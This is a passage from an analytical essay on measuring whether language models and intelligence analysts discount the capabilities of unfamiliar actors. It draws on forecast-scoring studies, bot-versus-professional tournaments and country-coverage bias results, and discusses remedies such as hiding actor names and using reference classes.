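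The wording of a prompt can change an answer as much as the actor does. Abboud and colleagues found considerable inconsistency when they reworded only the opening sentence of a prompt and kept the countries the same. Swapping rival countries added 1.24 points to that inconsistency on their 15-point scale, and swapping countries in the control pairs, which had no history of conflict, added 0.57. A capability test should therefore include rewordings of each dossier, so that the researcher can compare the gap between actors with the gap between two phrasings of the same text. If the dossiers appear in English and Arabic, every actor has to appear in both, or the researcher will confuse the effect of the language with that of the actor.

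### Giving analysts the same dossiers

Analysts should assess the same dossiers as the model, because comparing their judgments can show whether the model would correct the analysts' errors or add to them.

Each analyst can see only one version of a dossier because people remember what they have read, whereas a model can start afresh every time. A test on analysts therefore compares different people, who disagree for many reasons besides the actor's name. If their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 390 answers for each version. Forty analysts who each judged 20 dossiers could supply enough answers for two versions, but probably not for four. In practice, the test would need somewhat more answers, because answers from one analyst tend to resemble each other.

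Analysts may also guess the purpose of the experiment and correct for it. Mixing the dossiers with other work would make this less likely. Recruiting analysts who specialise in different regions would help too, since an actor unfamiliar to one may be familiar to another.

### A scored record of intelligence forecasts

Analysts' real forecasts are another source of evidence. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. Fifteen analysts in the unit's Middle East and Africa division wrote them between March 2005 and December 2011 and gave each a probability from 0/10 to 10/10. Outside experts then judged whether the events had happened.

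The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. They separated events that happened from events that didn't far better than the experts in Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting. Their calibration was also good, with a typical error of about 13 percentage points. Most of that error was underconfidence, meaning that their forecasts were too close to 50%. When Mandel and Barnes moved the forecasts further from 50%, for example by replacing 75% with 90% and 25% with 10%, the typical error fell to under 5 points. Underconfidence was greatest on difficult and important questions, which fits their suggestion that analysts are cautious because sceptical managers and officials will hold them to account. In a follow-up with 2,013 scorable forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) again found very good calibration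 with underconfidence.

This is strong evidence against the idea that intelligence analysts are generally poor judges of foreign events. It also supports Sherman Kent's claim that the famous failures are exceptions, at least for one small Canadian office. But underconfidence differs from underestimating an actor. An underconfident analyst raises low probabilities and lowers high ones, so they might put a militia's 5% chance of success at 15% and another's 95% chance at 85%, whereas a capability discount would lower both.

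The analysts' average forecast was within one percentage point of how often the events happened, but they could still have discounted some actor's capabilities. They predicted that some events would happen and that others would not, so errors from a consistently low opinion of that actor could have cancelled out in the average. Mandel and Barnes compared senior with junior analysts, easy with hard questions, important with less important ones, and short with long time frames, but did not compare forecasts about different actors.

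The study also left out the judgments most likely to concern capability. About 15% of the judgments in the reports were conditional, of the form "if they attack, they will probably take the city", and the study did not score them. The main analysis also excluded a fifth of the forecasts with numbers because their outcomes were too ambiguous. The 6% of forecasts on the wrong side of 50% amount to about 90 mistakes, and an average cannot show whether these were trivial or included the few that mattered most.

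### Bots against professional forecasters

Language models now have scored forecasting records as well. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which bots built on language models compete with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference was far too small to rule out chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

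The score compares the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 0.26 means the professionals gave the true outcome about 0.3% more probability than the bots, for example 60.2% against 60%. Bot quality still mattered a great deal. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

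Other comparisons give similar results. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports new results from a benchmark that compares models with people with excellent forecasting records. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of questions. He includes conditional forecasts among these other kinds, and most questions about capability take that form.

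These results make a large general bias in the best forecasting systems unlikely, but they provide little evidence about a discount on unfamiliar actors. Wilson's main findings compare teams, individuals and seasons, not the countries or groups in the questions. If one question in 20 were about an unfamiliar actor and the bots were 20 points too low on those questions alone, their average error over the whole tournament would be one point. Metaculus or ForecastBench could look for such an error by labelling each past question with the actor involved and whether "yes" would indicate higher or lower capability.

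One study with a useful breakdown of results is *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026), which asked two older models to predict whether deaths from armed conflict in a country would rise more than 30% above their recent level over the next 30 days. Nemkova grouped 22 countries by the number of English-language news articles per violent event or protest, which ranged from 0.29 for Myanmar to 63.9 for Israel. The figures in the table are derived from her published results for 660 cases.

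| Press coverage | Cases that escalated | Llama 3.3 predicted (signed error) | GPT-4o predicted (signed error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (7 countries, including Myanmar and Somalia) | 25% | 100% (+75 points) | 69% (+44 points) |
| Medium (11 countries, including Ukraine and Sudan) | 22% | 64% (+42 points) | 39% (+16 points) |
| High (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland) | 4% | 29% (+25 points) | 0% (−4 points) |

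Llama and GPT-4o both overpredicted violence most in the countries that the press covered least. Llama forecast an escalation in all 210 cases from those countries. In the most covered countries, GPT-4o never forecast an escalation, so it missed all five that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023.

Nemkova concludes that the models put countries into categories instead of forecasting. But the models received only a country's name and the dates. Without information about the past month, they could do little except judge the country. Rising deaths are also not a measure of capability, since they depend on what all sides want as well as what they can do. Still, the table shows that errors can differ greatly between well-known and little-known places, which a single average would have hidden.

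### Remedies to test

Warning a model or an analyst not to underestimate unfamiliar actors might raise every estimate, including those for forces that really are weak. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* notes that intelligence training usually aims to reduce a bias, although this requires knowing the bias's direction and size. Warnings against overconfidence, for example, may simply make analysts underconfident. Any remedy therefore needs testing both on dossiers where the force can do the task and on dossiers where it cannot. It succeeds only if the gap shrinks and the forecasts become more accurate.

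Telling models to be unbiased probably won't help much, since it did little in Salnikov and colleagues' experiment. Hiding the actor's name should work better in the swap test, where it removes the gap by design unless the model recognises the actor. It's unclear whether hiding the name improves forecasts, because the model also loses any relevant information it could have drawn from the name. Nemkova's study seems to offer only weak support for hiding names, because it compared models with a formula that had more recent data. The formula, which used recent deaths and events but no country names, scored 0.40 on a measure that rewards catching escalations without raising false alarms. Llama scored 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.33, no better than predicting an escalation every time. When Nemkova gave the models event counts for the previous three months, their scores fell to 0.25 and 0.17, but they still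 lacked the figures on deaths. To isolate the effect of the name, the same model would have to forecast from the same figures with and without it.

A compromise is to have the model estimate the probability from a nameless dossier, then tell it the name and require a reason for any change. An analyst can accept a reason such as "this army's last two offensives ran out of fuel" and reject one such as "forces of this kind rarely manage such operations". The researcher can later score both estimates to find out whether learning the name made the forecasts better or worse.

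An analyst can use a reference class to set the prior directly, by looking up how often similar forces have managed similar tasks and starting from that figure. If 8 of 40 militias that attacked defended airfields with drones destroyed any aircraft, the prior is 20%. Choosing the class is difficult. Among all militias, the share that could do it might be only 5%, and an analyst with a low opinion of this one may find the larger class more natural. Someone who hasn't seen the actor's name could choose the class instead, and the experiment could compare the results with those of analysts who chose it themselves.

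If a discount is stable, the researcher can correct for it arithmetically. For example, if a model has a b of −0.5 and gives an unfamiliar force 38%, the corrected figure is 50%. Mandel and Barnes improved the Canadian forecasts with a similar adjustment for underconfidence, but they advised against applying it to another organisation without studying that organisation's forecasts first. The same caution applies to models, since a new version may have a different bias or none. They also warned that readers may already be correcting the forecasts in their heads, so an adjustment could correct them twice.

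The best-known structured method is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed for the CIA. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations, marks in a table how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and rejects those that conflict with the most evidence. For the militia, this would at least put "it can destroy parked aircraft" on the list. But the ratings still depend on the judgment of the person or model that fills in the table. A model that rates staged drills as common among militias will mark the drone report as fitting both hypotheses, and the discount will remain.

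Experiments with analysts give the method little support. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people without professional experience of analysis. In a 2018 experiment by David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, analysts who had just learned the method were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no particular method. In the same experiment, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts cut the average error by 61%. But averaging would not remove a discount that all the analysts shared. The analysts were also working out which invented tribe a person belonged to, so no real actor's reputation could affect their answers. Challenging the accepted view can also fail, as it did with Israel's red teams in 2023.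 An experiment on a capability discount would need analysts or models to assess the same dossiers, with the actors' real names, both with and without each method.
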